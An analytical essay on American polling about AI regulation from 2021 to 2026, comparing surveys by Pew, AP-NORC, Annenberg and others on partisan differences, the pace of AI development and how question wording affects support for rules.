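### What people wrote in their own words

Pew asked the 37% of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain their main reason in their own words. Each reply could count in more than one category. Only 2% mentioned a lack of oversight and regulation, compared with 19% who mentioned job losses and 16% who mentioned surveillance, hacking or privacy. Another 20% gave no answer. Those who mentioned oversight and regulation made up less than 1% of all adults surveyed.

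An open-ended question shows what comes to mind without prompting, so these answers suggest that few Americans thought of AI mainly as a problem of regulation in 2021. They do not show how many would have supported regulation if Pew had asked about it. Pew asked what worried people, and regulation is usually a remedy for a worry. As an example of concern about privacy, Pew quoted a woman in her thirties who wrote that AI programs would infringe on people's privacy and "are not regulated enough".

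People who wrote about jobs may have wanted government to act too. In September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked Americans what the government's priorities on AI should be. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Ortutay and Sanders also spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who feared that self-driving trucks would take his job. Pew would have counted an answer like his as concern about jobs, whatever he wanted government to do about it.

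### Health care, chatbots and AI in general

Later surveys asked more directly about AI. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pew surveyed 11,004 adults about AI in health care, according to the research firm Advisory Board (2023). Cary Funk and other Pew researchers reported the results in *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*.

One question in that survey resembles the early-use question about brain chips. The news site IT-Online reports that 75% of respondents were more concerned that health care providers would adopt AI too fast, before fully understanding the risks for patients, while 23% were more concerned that providers would move too slowly and miss opportunities to improve patients' health. However, Pew asked about people's worries here and about their expectations in the early-use question. It also asked about health care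 providers rather than government, and a patient might want a hospital to wait without wanting a law that forces it to.

In a newer health survey of 3,488 adults, released in August 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them when using AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say over whether providers use it. The trade publication Healthcare Dive wrote that these findings echo the earlier concerns. But the questions were different, so the results do not show whether more or fewer people now think providers are moving too fast.

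Pew asked the regulation question about chatbots in July 2023, using nearly the same wording as in the 2022 report. This time, 67% answered "not far enough" and 31% "too far" (Pew Research Center, 2023), a much wider gap than for any technology in the earlier survey.

But Pew put this question only to people who had heard of ChatGPT, who were about three-quarters of the sample. The magazine Governing left this out when it reported the 67%. As a share of all adults, the people who gave that answer made up only about half:

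0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.50

Pew did not ask the remaining quarter. If they had split evenly, the national figure would have been about 63%, still higher than the 55% for driverless cars.

The most useful result for claims about AI regulation comes from Pew's August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults (topline in Pew Research Center, 2025). Pew asked about AI in general, did not limit the question to people who had heard of a particular product, and let respondents say they were not sure rather than making them choose a side. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports that 58% answered "not far enough" and 21% "too far", a ratio of nearly three to one.

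Bevan describes these people as saying that government had not gone far enough, but Pew asked about what government would do in future. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* also appears to contain an error. It says that 16% of the public and 21% of experts were unsure, but the public's answers add up to 100% only if 21% of the public were unsure, so Pew probably swapped the two figures.

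The AI experts Pew surveyed in 2024 also worried more about too little regulation than too much. Yet 47% of them were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of US adults, so people can worry about too little regulation without disliking the technology. The experts' answers also make it harder to dismiss the public's answers as ignorance, although the two groups could have very different rules in mind.

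### Whether Republicans still fear overregulation

When pollsters ask about AI in general, most Republicans no longer say they fear too much regulation. The table shows the share in each party who thought that regulation would not go far enough or, in the 2026 survey, that government had done too little.

| Date | Subject | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Driverless cars | 69% | 39% |
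| July 2023 | Chatbots (people who had heard of ChatGPT) | 75% | 59% |
| August 2024 | AI in general | 64% | 55% |
| February–March 2026 | AI in general (government has done "too little") | 77% | 53% |

The 2023 figures are from Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT*. The 2026 figures are from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and found that 65% overall thought government had done too little to regulate AI. Unlike Pew, Annenberg counted independents separately.

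The sample probably included around 400 Republicans. That would give a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 53% may not reflect a majority of all Republicans. But at most 47% of the Republicans in the sample could have thought that government had done too much, and the share is lower if any thought it had done about the right amount.

These surveys cannot show how many Republicans changed their minds, because Pew asked about specific applications in 2021 and has since asked about chatbots and AI in general. A Republican could fear overregulation of driverless cars and also want tighter rules for chatbots. Most Republicans may still fear overregulation of exoskeletons.

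The answers probably also depend on who is in power, since the regulation question is partly about how people expect government to behave. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, the order had reversed, with shares of 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In a separate Pew survey in March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while the newsletter Tech Brew (2025) gives the figure for Democrats as 36%.

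Some Democrats who say government has done too little may be expressing their view of Trump. Democrats have also become more worried about AI itself. Pew found that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025.

The Republican results are harder to explain by who was in power, because more than half wanted more regulation under both presidents. In 2024, at least 25% of Republicans must have lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively while also worrying that it would not go far enough:

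70 + 55 − 100 = 25

In the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, the researchers behind a 2025 poll report that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict AI regulation, a 12-point gap. They say that party makes no difference, because it had no significant effect once they accounted for other characteristics. One of those characteristics was ideology, which overlaps heavily with party in the United States, so their analysis suggests only that party adds little once ideology is known.

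### Whether AI is moving too fast

Several polls in 2026 asked about the speed of AI development rather than its regulation, and their results were very similar. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view.

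| | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | – |

AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its respondents, so almost none were recorded as unsure. If many people had picked "too fast" only because they had to choose an answer, AP-NORC's share for it should have been clearly higher than Pew's. It was only one point higher, while the combined share for the other two answers was 14 points higher. This suggests that "too fast" was not mainly a guess, though the comparison is rough because the surveys were seven months apart and used different panels.

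People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting government to slow it down. They might prefer that companies slow down voluntarily, or think government would make things worse. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI.

### Support for rules that have a cost

Most of these questions mentioned no drawback to regulation. AP-NORC's list of priorities included some that regulation might hinder, but respondents rated each one separately. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. At least three in ten must therefore have rated both highly, and the poll does not show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

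In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked voters about regulating AI if doing so might give China the lead. A majority preferred stricter rules despite that risk, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned the risk.

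This choice was realistic, since Trump has used competition with China as an argument against slowing AI down. But it is a limited test of support for regulation, because people who do not care much about staying ahead give up little by choosing stricter rules. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI. Questions about slower progress have the same problem, because the 64% who think AI is developing too fast may welcome a slowdown.

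A harder test would involve something that people want from AI, such as medical advances. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. Pew's 2022 health care question came close to such a test, because one of its answers mentioned missed opportunities to improve patients' health. In the same survey, 38% thought that using AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments would lead to better health outcomes. Combined with the 75% who feared that providers would move too fast, this gives a minimum overlap of 13%:

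75 + 38 − 100 = 13

At least a third of the people who expected better outcomes were therefore still more worried about haste than delay. They had a reason to see delay as harmful, although Pew did not tell them how long a delay would last or how many patients it would affect.

A critic could argue that polls on AI regulation partly create the majorities they report. Few people brought up regulation unprompted in 2021, and if a question presents safer AI with no drawbacks, respondents have little reason to refuse. Groups that want regulation also run some of the polls. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, found that 82% of Democratic and 77% of Republican voters thought the industry needed regulatory guardrails to remain safe, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. Anyone who disagreed with that statement would almost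 have to say that safety was unimportant.

The majority support for regulating AI does not depend on one sponsor or wording. Pew, which takes no position on policy, found it even when people could say they were not sure. Annenberg found it when asking about government's record, and Change Research found it when mentioning a possible cost. Tech Brew also cites a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation that found similar agreement between the parties. That programme usually gives respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides before they answer, which makes uninformed agreement less likely. AI has also become a more prominent political issue since 2021. Ortutay and Sanders note that AI data centres featured in major races before the 2026 midterm elections.

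This reply is convincing evidence that most Americans favour more regulation of AI in principle. It is less convincing as evidence of support for particular rules, on which people may disagree. In May 2026, Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters and found that they largely agreed on the need for AI regulation. But they were split on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries, with 51% in favour and 49% preferring that it act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act alone.
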